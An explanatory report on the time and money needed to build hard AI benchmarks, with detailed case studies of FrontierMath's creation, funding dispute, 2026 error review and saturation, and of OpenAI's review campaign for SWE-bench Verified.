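# The time and cost of building AI evaluations at the frontier of difficulty

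## How a hard evaluation is built and what it costs

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, and its most common form is the benchmark. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a review of 24 benchmarks, defines one as a dataset and a metric that together represent a task or ability and that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. A benchmark consists of items (questions, problems or longer tasks), a rule for grading responses, and a score, usually the percentage of items a model gets right. Developers report these scores when they release a model, and benchmarks also have a role in policy, for example under Article 51 of the EU AI Act.

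For years, benchmark builders could collect questions cheaply from exams, competitions and textbooks. The strongest models now answer most such questions, so comparing them requires questions that few people can write. Writing these takes months, and the models improve in the meantime. Lead time is the number of months from the decision to build a test to the first published scores on it. Useful life is the number of months after release during which the test still separates the strongest models. On the podcast of Epoch AI, a research institute that builds benchmarks, Anson Ho said that most benchmarks stay useful for months and the very best for a year or two. He was giving an impression in conversation, but he is well placed to judge.

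### Floor, ceiling and saturation

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, treat the relation between capability and score as an S-curve. They give each model a number for its capability, and each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for its slope. When a model's capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, its score stays at the floor, which is 25% if the model is guessing among four options. When the two are about equal, the score rises in proportion to capability, and beyond that it levels off at the ceiling. Models at the floor or the ceiling get the same score even if one is better than another, so a benchmark can rank models only in the middle range, which they now cross quickly.

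Headroom is the gap between the best current score and the highest score the test can measure. That maximum may be below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 5 of 100 items, a model that answers every item correctly scores 95%. Some tests report a time horizon instead of a percentage. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The doubling time is how long it takes that horizon to double. Headroom on these tests is measured in hours or days of human work.

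A benchmark reaches saturation when the best models score so near the attainable maximum that their scores no longer separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn the crowding at the top into a number. They take the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅, divide the gap by its standard error, and convert the result R into an index between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, with SE² = [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n

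S = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of items, and the square root keeps very large tests from dominating the comparison. On a test of 400 items where the top five models score from 88% to 92%, S is about 0.84. If they score from 40% to 60%, S is about 0.19. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 and above as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined reached that level. They acknowledge that five models stuck together at 10% would also produce a high value. They call that state stagnation, and a stagnant test may separate models again once one of them pulls ahead.

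A rougher sign of a test's age is that developers leave it out of their reports. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 contain no scores for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Saturation is the likely reason, although a developer can also drop a test because of its cost or an unflattering result.

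### The stages of construction

There is no standard schedule for building an evaluation. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comment from NIST, the US standards institute, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) divides the work into five phases, from design to release, and Reuel and colleagues also include maintenance and retirement. A hard test needs finer divisions because its stages differ in who gets paid and in how much extra staff can shorten them.

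The rest of the work cannot start until the specification is written. A few senior people decide which ability to test, what form the answers will take and how to interpret the score. The cost is their salaries, and a larger committee would not finish sooner. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, advises builders to try a sample task on a current model before they write any infrastructure. Otherwise, a team may spend six months on software and then find that models can already do the task.

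Recruitment requires outreach, contracts and training. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, describe a mathematics benchmark funded with about $550,000 from the South Korean government. They found 72 of the 86 contributors to their main submission system by writing to departments and individuals, and the other 14 through an open website. Adding recruiters speeds this up until there are no more qualified people to find. Each recruit then needs instruction. For the test of research-level physics described in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave every physicist an introduction of at least an hour.

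Adding people shortens the writing stage more than any other, because a hundred experts can draft a hundred items at once. Experts worked in parallel this way to write the commissioned mathematics problems in FrontierMath. The builder pays by the hour or by the item. Son and colleagues paid between $36 and $3,623 per accepted question, from a pool of $260,000, and their contributors often needed a day or more to write a question in the hardest part. Zhu and colleagues report an average of more than 40 hours of expert effort for each of their 71 full challenges. That is over 2,840 hours in total, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work for one person.

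Authors then test their drafts on current models. Son and colleagues set up three gates of progressively stronger open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and reserved the last gate for questions that all the large ones failed. For *CMT-Benchmark* (2025), a test of condensed-matter theory, authors worked in a spreadsheet that sent their drafts to four commercial models and graded the replies, so that they could raise the difficulty step by step. This stage costs money for model usage and, above all, for the author's rewriting. Many authors can work in parallel, but each item has to be tested before its author can rewrite it. Failure by every model doesn't prove that an item is hard, because the item may be broken.

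Validation checks that each item is clear, solvable and correctly graded. In *VIALS* (2026), a test on images from the life sciences, a second and often a third expert answers each item without seeing the author's answer, and the item stays only if the answers agree or the experts resolve the difference. Many items fail validation. Reviewers rejected about 25% of the tasks they saw for *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual coding test, even though automated checks had already removed the worst. For *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which covers office software, only 45% of candidate tasks survived, many after two or three rounds. Adding reviewers speeds up validation, if they can be found. At Epoch AI, Burnham reviews every problem in one of the institute's mathematics tests and considers his own review a limiting factor. Even with more reviewers, the rounds on a single item happen one after another,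 and Zhu and colleagues needed three or more, up to ten in extreme cases.

A human baseline is the measured time or score of skilled people on the same items. Testing can't start until the items are finished, though the sessions can run in parallel. Son and colleagues gave five teams of five people 79 problems and a nominal 4.5 hours. They report compensation of $340, or $8,500 in total if that is the figure per person. Together, the teams solved 50.6% of the problems. The team of PhD-level researchers did worse than the best undergraduates, which Son and colleagues attribute to a format that favours contest training. The baseline was cheap, but a few hours for 79 problems, some of which took a day or more each to write, gives researchers little chance to use what they know.

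Engineers can start building the grading software once the answer format is fixed, while the experts are still writing. Zhu and colleagues describe their grader as labour-intensive to build. It accepts numbers within a tolerance and algebraic expressions in equivalent forms, and it runs short programs on test cases. Graders also need validation. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tests models on long command-line tasks, includes a task only if the reference solution earns full marks on every hidden test case.

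Security work starts with the first draft and never quite ends. Contamination occurs when test items or their answers reach a model's training data, so that the model may recall an answer it was supposed to work out. The usual defence is a holdout set of items or answers that the builder withholds from developers so that scores can be checked independently. NIST has launched a programme based on this principle, which PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes as testing on blind data. Zhu and colleagues keep the answers to 70 of their 71 challenges private. Their grading server accepts only complete batches, at most ten a day from each account, so that nobody can test answers one at a time. Secrecy helps keep scores meaningful, but it is less clear whether it keeps a benchmark useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation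 between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their sixty were private.

The team can release the evaluation only after nearly all of this work is done. It then runs the current models, writes the documentation and publishes. Son and colleagues did the work between August and December 2025 and published in May 2026, so their lead time was about nine months if they decided to build the evaluation when the work began. The highest scores they report are from Gemini 3 Pro (30.4% on the hardest part) and GPT-5 (26.4%). By early that month, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) was already discussing GPT-5.5 Pro.

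A small staff has to maintain the test for as long as anyone uses it. They correct faulty items, answer complaints, keep the server running and eventually announce the test's retirement. They may also backfill results by running older models on a newer test to recover the earlier part of the trend.

### Why difficulty raises the cost

The effect is clearest in checking. Experts for *VIALS* took an average of 16 minutes to answer an item and justify the answer. For *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), one specialist in machine learning and one in finance spent a total of 118 hours, or about 24 minutes per problem. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level mathematics, paid PhD students $26 per review, but they only had to judge whether each statement was complete and clear, not solve it. *Riemann-Bench* (2026) is at the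 far end, with 25 problems drawn from research that routinely took the authors weeks. One 40-hour week is 100 times as long as the 24 minutes above, and several authors thought their own colleagues would struggle with the problems.

Few builders can afford blind solving at that level, so they have someone read the author's solution instead. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a set of ten research problems assembled between March and May 2026, sent each solution in the first round to one referee suggested by the problem's author. Someone who has already seen the solution is less likely to notice that the question can be read another way, so checks on the hardest items can cost more and still be weaker.

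Question writing follows the same pattern. In Son and colleagues' main system, the five contributors who submitted the most questions were students. They sent in 434, mostly for the easier part. The five highest earners, mostly faculty, received $68,000 in total for questions that went mostly into the hardest part, and the two groups did not overlap. The whole $550,000 averages about $480 for each of the collection's 1,141 items, but that average doesn't show how pay varied with difficulty. The effort needed to reach a given level of difficulty also changes over time. One contributor recalled that in 2025 a single niche paper could yield a hard problem, but that as models got better at search, an item increasingly had to combine several papers.

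Because each item is expensive, the tests are small and their scores are imprecise. On a test of 25 problems, each answer is worth four percentage points, and the usual standard error of a score near 50% is ten points.

### An invented item, from draft to release

The item below and its hours are invented for illustration. The hours are roughly in line with the 40 hours that Zhu and colleagues report.

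A builder wants to test counting arguments. A mathematician drafts a question about how many ways the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match, counting colourings that differ only by a symmetry as one. A current model solves it in minutes with a program that tries every case. She enlarges the network until only a structural argument works, and the model fails. A checker who has not seen her answer then gets a different number, because he counted mirror images as the same colouring and she counted them as different. The wording allows both readings, so she adds a clause, and a second checker, starting from scratch, gets her result.

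| Stage | Work on the invented item | Hours | Waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | Share of planning for the whole test | 2 | Nothing |
| Recruit | Contact, contract, briefing | 2 | Specification |
| Write | Draft and full solution | 16 | Recruitment |
| Try on models | Trial, larger network, second trial | 12 | Draft |
| Validate | Blind check (9), repair (3), second blind check (10) | 22 | Rewritten item |
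| Human baseline | Three mathematicians, six hours each | 18 | Validated item |
| Build the grader | Accept the number as digits or as a formula | 4 | Answer format |
| Secure | Storage and access | 1 | Draft |
| Release | Share of model runs and write-up | 1 | All of the above |
| Maintain | Queries in the first year | 2 | Release |
| Total | | 80 | |

The three baseline sessions and the work on the grader can all happen at the same time. That leaves 61 hours of work that must be done in sequence, which extra staff can't shorten. If everyone involved works on the project one day a week, this takes about eight weeks. A hundred such items would take the same eight weeks with a hundred authors and enough checkers. If half the drafts failed the final check, each item that passed would require 134 hours of work in total, including 54 hours spent on a draft that failed.

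### Building cost and running cost

Those are one-time costs of building the test. Each time a model takes it, there are further costs for model usage, machine time, and any grading done by a person or another model. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face platform, reports that running one frontier model on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, can cost $2,829. A run on PaperBench, where a model must replicate twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. The article also reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once each.

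A single run is weak evidence of reliability. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, performance can fall from 60% on one run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. Running everything on the leaderboard eight times would bring its total cost to roughly $320,000. Evaluators can cut computing costs a hundredfold or more on simple question sets and keep nearly the same ranking, but for tests in which a model acts over many steps, the best reduction is 2- to 3.5-fold, according to the article.

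Waiting would also make runs cheaper. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that the price of reaching a given score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, while thorough evaluation of the newest capabilities costs millions annually. Evaluators who want to measure a capability when it first appears have to pay the higher early price. Even with their grant, Son and colleagues lacked the money and computing power to run systems with larger computing budgets, such as GPT-5 Pro, which they expected to score higher on their hardest questions.

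## FrontierMath: mathematics problems written to order

FrontierMath is a set of original, unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI paid mathematicians to write, with funding from OpenAI. By July 2025 it had 350 problems. The first 300 make up Tiers 1–3, which range from undergraduate to research level, and the other 50 make up Tier 4, which is harder. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days.

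A computer grades every answer. The model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression. This keeps grading costs low but limits what authors can ask, because each problem needs an answer that a program can check against the key and that a model can't easily guess. Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician in Poznań who wrote a problem for Tier 4, had instructions to make his answer a very large number so that models couldn't easily guess it, according to Research in Poland (2025). His written solution runs to 13 dense pages.

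### From the pilot to Tier 4

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. A LessWrong commenter who says he advised the project at that stage recalls that the team was concentrating on problems at the level of the Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He says he told them to aim for research level. OpenAI later commissioned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which gives no date for the pilot or the commission.

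The earliest usable date is September 2024, when Epoch AI hired Elliot Glazer, who had recently finished a doctorate in mathematics, to work on the benchmark, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. The forum user meemi also places the start of the writing around then and dates the paper to 7 November (*All of meemi's Comments + Replies*). The best models at the time solved less than 2% of the problems. The lead time was therefore about two months from the first reported work to the first scores, plus the time spent on the pilot and the negotiations with OpenAI.

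Two months was enough only because Epoch AI announced the benchmark before it was complete. The version of 26 November 2024 had 180 problems, and the full 300 were ready on 28 February 2025, nearly six months after Glazer's hiring. This was close to the seven-month contract expected in an advertisement for the project lead, which another LessWrong reader found. Accounts of how many mathematicians contributed range from over 60 to about 100.

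The problems became harder on average as the set grew. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, the November version was 25% Tier 1, 50% Tier 2 and 25% Tier 3, and the February version was 20%, 40% and 40%. If Epoch AI kept its ratings of the older problems, 75 of the 120 problems it added that winter were in Tier 3, the research level. The contributors were still producing about 40 problems a month.

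The start date of Tier 4 is less certain. Scientific American reports that Glazer moved on to it after finding, by April 2025, that OpenAI's o4-mini could solve around 20% of the existing problems. But Epoch AI had disclosed early that year, while still finishing the first 300 problems, that OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set. The first scores came in July 2025, so Tier 4's lead time was about three months counted from April, or five or more counted from the commission. The longer figure fits the definition better, because the decision to build came with the commission.

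Few people could write problems at this level. Contributors signed a nondisclosure agreement and communicated only through the messaging app Signal, because a language model might scan ordinary email and learn the problems. Progress was slow, so Epoch AI brought 30 mathematicians to Berkeley for a weekend. Epoch AI's *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* gives the dates as 17–18 May and lists five judges, one each for topology, analysis, number theory, combinatorics and algebraic geometry.

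Epoch AI expected each participant to arrive with a problem built around a technique from their own research. Colleagues in neighbouring fields then helped make it harder for current models, and the judges assessed these problems along with others written earlier in the project. Ken Ono, a number theorist at the University of Virginia and one of the judges, gave o4-mini a question he considered a good PhD-level problem. Over about ten minutes, he watched it find the relevant literature, solve a simpler version and then answer the full question.

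The group ended the weekend with ten questions that the model couldn't solve; many other proposals failed. Thirty people working for two days comes to six person-days per question, not counting preparation at home. This is similar to the specialist time the physicists needed for each CritPt challenge.

### What is known about the cost

Neither Epoch AI nor OpenAI disclosed the size of the commission when the arrangement became public. A commenter on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* estimated it at $400,000 to $2 million, based on two job advertisements. The project lead would earn $200,000 a year for an expected seven months, which the commenter rounded down to $100,000. Authors would get $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, and full-time contributors a further $2,000 a month for two to four months.

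The commenter assumed a benchmark of about 1,000 problems, but OpenAI commissioned 300, so the table changes that number and keeps the other assumptions. In the middle and high cases, the third term multiplies the number of full-time contributors by their monthly pay and by three months, and the final factor adds overheads such as taxes.

| Case | Sum with 300 problems | Total | Forum total with 1,000 |
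|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $100,000 + 300 × $300 | $190,000 | $400,000 |
| Middle | ($100,000 + 300 × $500 + 10 × $2,000 × 3) × 1.3 | $403,000 | about $900,000 |
| High | ($100,000 + 300 × $1,000 + 60 × $2,000 × 3) × 1.5 | $1,140,000 | about $2 million |

This works out at between $630 and $3,800 per problem. Soohak cost less per problem on average, but it included many easier items. The high case probably overestimates contributors' time, since it assumes 60 people working full time for three months. That costs $360,000 before overheads, which is more than the problems themselves cost. Many of the contributors were probably academics who wrote a few problems in their spare time. But all three cases leave out engineers, managers and any payment for drafts that Epoch AI rejected, and they have no separate line for reviewers. The advertisements are evidence of pay rates, but the head counts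 and overheads are guesses.

The figure most often cited for Tier 4 is $7,500 per problem, which is 7.5 to 25 times the advertised rate for Tiers 1–3. It comes from one Scientific American article, which describes it as a reward authors earned for each problem o4-mini could not solve. If all 50 problems earned the reward, authors received $375,000 in total. Epoch AI's own pages on the symposium mention travel stipends and an award for the best problem, but do not give a rate.

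Adding the two parts gives about $570,000 to $1.5 million for authors, the project lead and the assumed overheads, excluding travel to the symposium. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Anson Ho cited FrontierMath as a benchmark that took a lot of effort, then said that building such benchmarks now means having to spend millions of dollars. He gave no budget for FrontierMath, but given his remark, the upper end of the range does not seem too high.

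### Who owns the problems and who can see them

OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. It has the statements and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 for which it gets only the statements. Epoch AI can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions or answers to anyone else.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, but not to the other 53. In Tier 4, OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems and neither for the other 20.

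The public and most of the mathematicians learned about these terms late. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. The FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support only then, in a new version. In January 2025 an Epoch AI contractor, posting on LessWrong as meemi, complained that the people writing the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch AI had told them to keep their problems off email and shared online editors to prevent leaks. Meemi believed that many of them assumed the problems would stay private and only Epoch AI would run the test. Meemi also said that some would have declined the work if they had known an AI developer was funding it.

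Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in the same discussion. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch AI from naming its funder or describing the funder's access until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told some contributors that an AI laboratory was funding the work, but not systematically and without naming the laboratory. It later conceded that the contract allowed it to tell every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor. The restriction on naming OpenAI therefore doesn't explain why so many contributors knew nothing about any company's involvement. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they began, and it discloses both on its web page for the Berkeley symposium.

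The dispute also raised doubts about OpenAI's score. The critic Gary Marcus called the public presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). OpenAI had run the test itself, and the holdout set that could have been used to check the result did not exist yet. In his apology, Besiroglu described the set as if it were in place, but Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch AI was still developing it. Glazer personally thought the score was legitimate, but he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

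Epoch AI's own runs produced much lower scores. For o3-mini, a smaller model, OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI measured 11%. OpenAI may have given the model more computing time and better tools, and it may have used the older set of 180 problems, so the gap is not evidence of cheating. But it makes a FrontierMath score hard to interpret without knowing who ran the test and how.

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One reader told him to get that in writing, and a contributor replied that a written promise would be little comfort because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept it. Other readers worried more about frequent testing. A company with the answers can score every experimental version of a model and keep the changes that raise the score, improving its methods without training on the problems. According to meemi, OpenAI denied using FrontierMath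 data to guide the development of o1 or o3. meemi found the denial plausible because OpenAI had received the problems only shortly before o3's announcement.

The holdout set gives some evidence on leakage. If a model had memorised solutions, it should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those in Tiers 1–3 and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4 it did better on the held-out problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, but the sets are small. With 53 held-out problems, the standard error of the difference in Tiers 1–3 is about 7.5 percentage points, so a real advantage of less than about 15 points could easily go undetected. The comparison also would not detect the effects of frequent testing, which would raise scores on both sets.

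### The human baseline

Epoch AI measured human performance in a competition at MIT, with funding from Open Philanthropy. About forty people, a mix of specialists and exceptional undergraduates, competed in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could use the internet and write code, but could not consult AI tools or anyone outside the team. Seven of the problems were accessible to strong undergraduates, and the other sixteen suited the participants' specialities.

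The prizes were $1,000, $800 and $400, and everyone else received $150. If each prize went to a whole team, the payments came to about $6,000. The baseline therefore cost far less than the problems, as Soohak's did.

The eight teams each solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. Together they solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved. The model o4-mini, on a medium setting, solved 22%, or five problems. No team had specialists in all four advanced fields, so the average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. The combined figure is biased upward, because it counts eight human attempts at each problem and only one by the model.

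These numbers are difficult to apply to the whole benchmark because about 70% of the competition problems were Tier 3, compared with 40% of the full set. Epoch AI reweighted the results by tier and got 30% for the average team and 52% for the combined teams. But the same reweighting gives o4-mini a predicted score of about 37% on the full benchmark, and it scored 19%, possibly because the easier competition problems were unusually easy for their tiers. Epoch AI chose a human baseline of 30–50% and acknowledged that it was ambiguous. More time would probably have raised the baseline, since participants who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem alone.

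The result is useful context, but it is a range, so it gives no clear threshold for a model to pass. Epoch AI expected AI to exceed the whole range by the end of 2025. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% late that year, in the middle of the range, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached the top of it in March 2026 with 50%.

### The correction of 2026

Errors in the problems took a long time to find. A formula in the first public sample made no sense as written, but no reader reported it until early 2025, about four months after publication. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grading program, and fixing it gave five GPT models or settings a point they had already earned. The other had an error in its statement, so Epoch AI reran the stronger models on it. Epoch AI also found that several models had correctly answered a misprinted public sample problem as printed, while the official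 answer was for the problem its author had intended.

On 11 May 2026 a much larger problem became public. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carries a notice from that day saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid and began a full human review. It finished a month later. As Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records, version 2 came out on 12 June with these changes:

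| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |

Epoch AI's early review of the benchmark suggested that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction, which would be 17 or 18 of the 350. The 2026 review found 147 that did.

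The share of faulty problems was slightly lower in Tier 4 than in Tiers 1–3, so there is little evidence that the way Epoch AI paid for Tier 4 led to more errors. It could have done so, because Epoch AI offered a reward for problems that defeated o4-mini, and a problem with a wrong answer in the key will defeat any model. Unless a checker catches the mistake, it earns the reward too. Tier 4 lost 14% of its problems outright, compared with less than 2% for Tiers 1–3. Perhaps its authors and judges checked more carefully, but the errors they missed were harder to repair.

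A better explanation for the late discovery is that good checkers were scarce until models became good enough to check the answers. When a model that solves 2% of the problems disagrees with the answer key, that is almost no evidence that the key is wrong, but when several strong models agree on a different answer, the key is worth rechecking. Secrecy also limited how many people could notice a mistake. Errors remained for months even in the public samples, and far fewer people had access to the private problems.

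Scores on the corrected version 2 were higher across the board, but the models ranked similarly, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released, took the lead with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI reran a selection of older models on version 2, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Those reruns are the right basis for comparing older models with newer ones, because scores from the two versions aren't on the same scale.

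Because of the faults, models had much less room to improve on the old version than it appeared. If they could earn no points on the problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed, the maximum score on Tiers 1–3 was about 57%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was nearly nine tenths of that. If only a third of all the problems were out of reach, the maximum was 67%, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored three quarters of it. Some of the faulty problems were probably still solvable, so the true maximum may have been higher than either figure.

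Nobody outside the review could have seen this at the time. In October 2025, models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Some of the remaining problems were unsolved because of errors in the test, but a reader would naturally have put them all down to the difficulty of the mathematics. The later discussion of detecting growth in capability covers how such errors affect a trend line.

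### How long Tier 4 stayed useful

The scores below come from different set-ups, so comparing them shows progress only roughly. In November 2025, for example, Epoch AI let models use ten times as many tokens (the fragments of text they read and write) because more and more runs were hitting the old limit.

| Date | System | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best at announcement | under 2% | |
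| December 2024 | o3, run by OpenAI | just over 25% | |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | about 20% | |
| July 2025 | Best at Tier 4's launch | | about 5% |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 24.8% | |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | | 31% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | | 48% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, version 2 | 87% | 88% |
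| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, version 2 | | 97.6% |

The launch figure for Tier 4, which comes from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, corresponds to two or three of the 48 private problems. Grok 4 solved one that month, in a run with connection errors on eight problems. With scores this low, the test could hardly rank the models. GPT-5 Pro set its record in October by solving six problems, one more than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* calls insignificant. By then, models had solved nine problems between them.

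Scores rose quickly after that. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January, according to longform.social's *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026). GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March, and one of its successes showed how an author can misjudge a problem's difficulty. The model appears to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. This was within the rules, since Epoch AI allows web search on unpublished problems.

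The 48% in May came from a system built to help research mathematicians, described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which solved 23 of 48 problems. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems and collected the answers themselves, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work. The paper also states that the system had no limit on model calls or tokens, whereas Epoch AI's standard runs stop at a million tokens. The result therefore reliably shows what the system could do with that budget, but it is a poor basis for ranking the system against single models.

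The increase from 48% in May to 88% in June is very hard to interpret as progress, because both the system and the answer key had changed. Version 2 has 41 private Tier 4 problems, so 88% means 36 solved. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved 40, or 97.6%, a figure that noze's *GPT-6 Astra* also gives. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98% and calls the tier saturated. QbitAI reports that the model later solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and that Epoch AI also declared the tier saturated.

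That gives Tier 4 a useful life of about 14 months at most, from July 2025 to September 2026. People close to the project had expected longer. Epoch AI wrote in its description of the tier that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2025, Naskręcki predicted saturation in two to three years, and it took one. In the spring of 2026, when the best score on Tiers 1–3 was 50%, the FrontierMath team expected saturation within a year or two, according to HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. Tier 4 reached it in about six months. The hidden errors partly explain that last misjudgement, because they made a score of 50% look much further from the ceiling than it was.

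Tier 4 could separate the strongest models well for less than 14 months. Until late 2025 the leaders had scores near zero and were one or two problems apart, and by June 2026 the best model had only five private problems left to solve. The test was therefore most useful for roughly seven months, and it had taken three to six months to build. By the time GPT-6 Astra saturated it, Epoch AI had already turned to unsolved mathematics, with FrontierMath: Open Problems in January 2026 and FrontierMath Erdős in September.

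## SWE-bench Verified: paying developers to check existing tasks

SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, reuses repairs that programmers had already made to real software, whereas mathematicians had to invent every FrontierMath problem. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source projects, and 850 of them come from the web framework Django, according to Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). Tasks collected this way cost almost nothing to write, and the expense is in finding out which are fair. In 2024 OpenAI paid 93 developers to check tasks for fairness, and it published the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified.

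### How a repair becomes a test item

Programmers who find a bug in an open-source project usually report it by opening an issue on GitHub, a site for storing and maintaining code. Someone then submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code for the project's maintainers to review and merge. The pull request often includes unit tests, short programs that check whether code behaves as intended.

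Each item consists of the text of the issue, a copy of the code from before the repair, and the unit tests. The model gets the issue and the code, and has to edit the files so that all the tests pass, without ever seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and pass after the human repair, so they check whether the model has fixed the problem. The others pass both before and after the repair, so they check whether the model has broken anything else.

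A script can collect each task's question, grader (a set of tests) and reference solution (the "gold patch") from a project's history. The gold patch passes the tests, but the maintainers wrote those tests to check their own repair, so a different repair that works equally well may fail.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user reported that one function accepts a setting called "copy" but ignores it, and asked whether he was missing something. A model given this issue first has to guess whether the behaviour is a bug. It could then reasonably either make the setting work or remove it.

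Either repair would fail. The maintainers had decided in the pull request discussion to keep the useless setting for a while and warn users that it would disappear. Their test passes only if the code produces that warning in their exact words, including two software version numbers. The issue doesn't mention the warning, and the model can't read the discussion, so it has almost no chance of passing.

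Other items are fine. In one from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the issue shows a short expression that crashes the program, and the test checks that it now gives the right result. A reviewer has to be able to read the issue, the repair and the tests in the context of the whole project to tell the two kinds apart.

### The 2024 campaign

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities, but unfair tasks make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 samples and used them to test applicants. The 93 developers who passed then checked 1,699 samples, a random selection of about three quarters of the benchmark. Three developers labelled each sample separately, for a total of 5,097 reviews, or about 55 per person.

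Each reviewer answered two questions on a scale from 0 to 3:

| Severity | Is the issue clear? | Do the tests accept valid solutions? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes, the requirements are clear | They accept all reasonable solutions |
| 1 | Some details are missing, but a developer can infer them | They may reject a few unusual solutions |
| 2 | It is vague and has several possible readings | They reject several reasonable solutions |
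| 3 | It is nearly impossible to act on without more information | They are far too narrow or too broad |

OpenAI rejected a sample if any of its three reviewers gave it a 2 or a 3 on either question, even if the other two thought it acceptable. Reviewers could also flag other serious problems. By these rules, 38.3% of the samples had unclear issues and 61.1% had unfair tests. Some samples had both problems and some were rejected for other reasons, so OpenAI rejected 68.3% of the samples in total.

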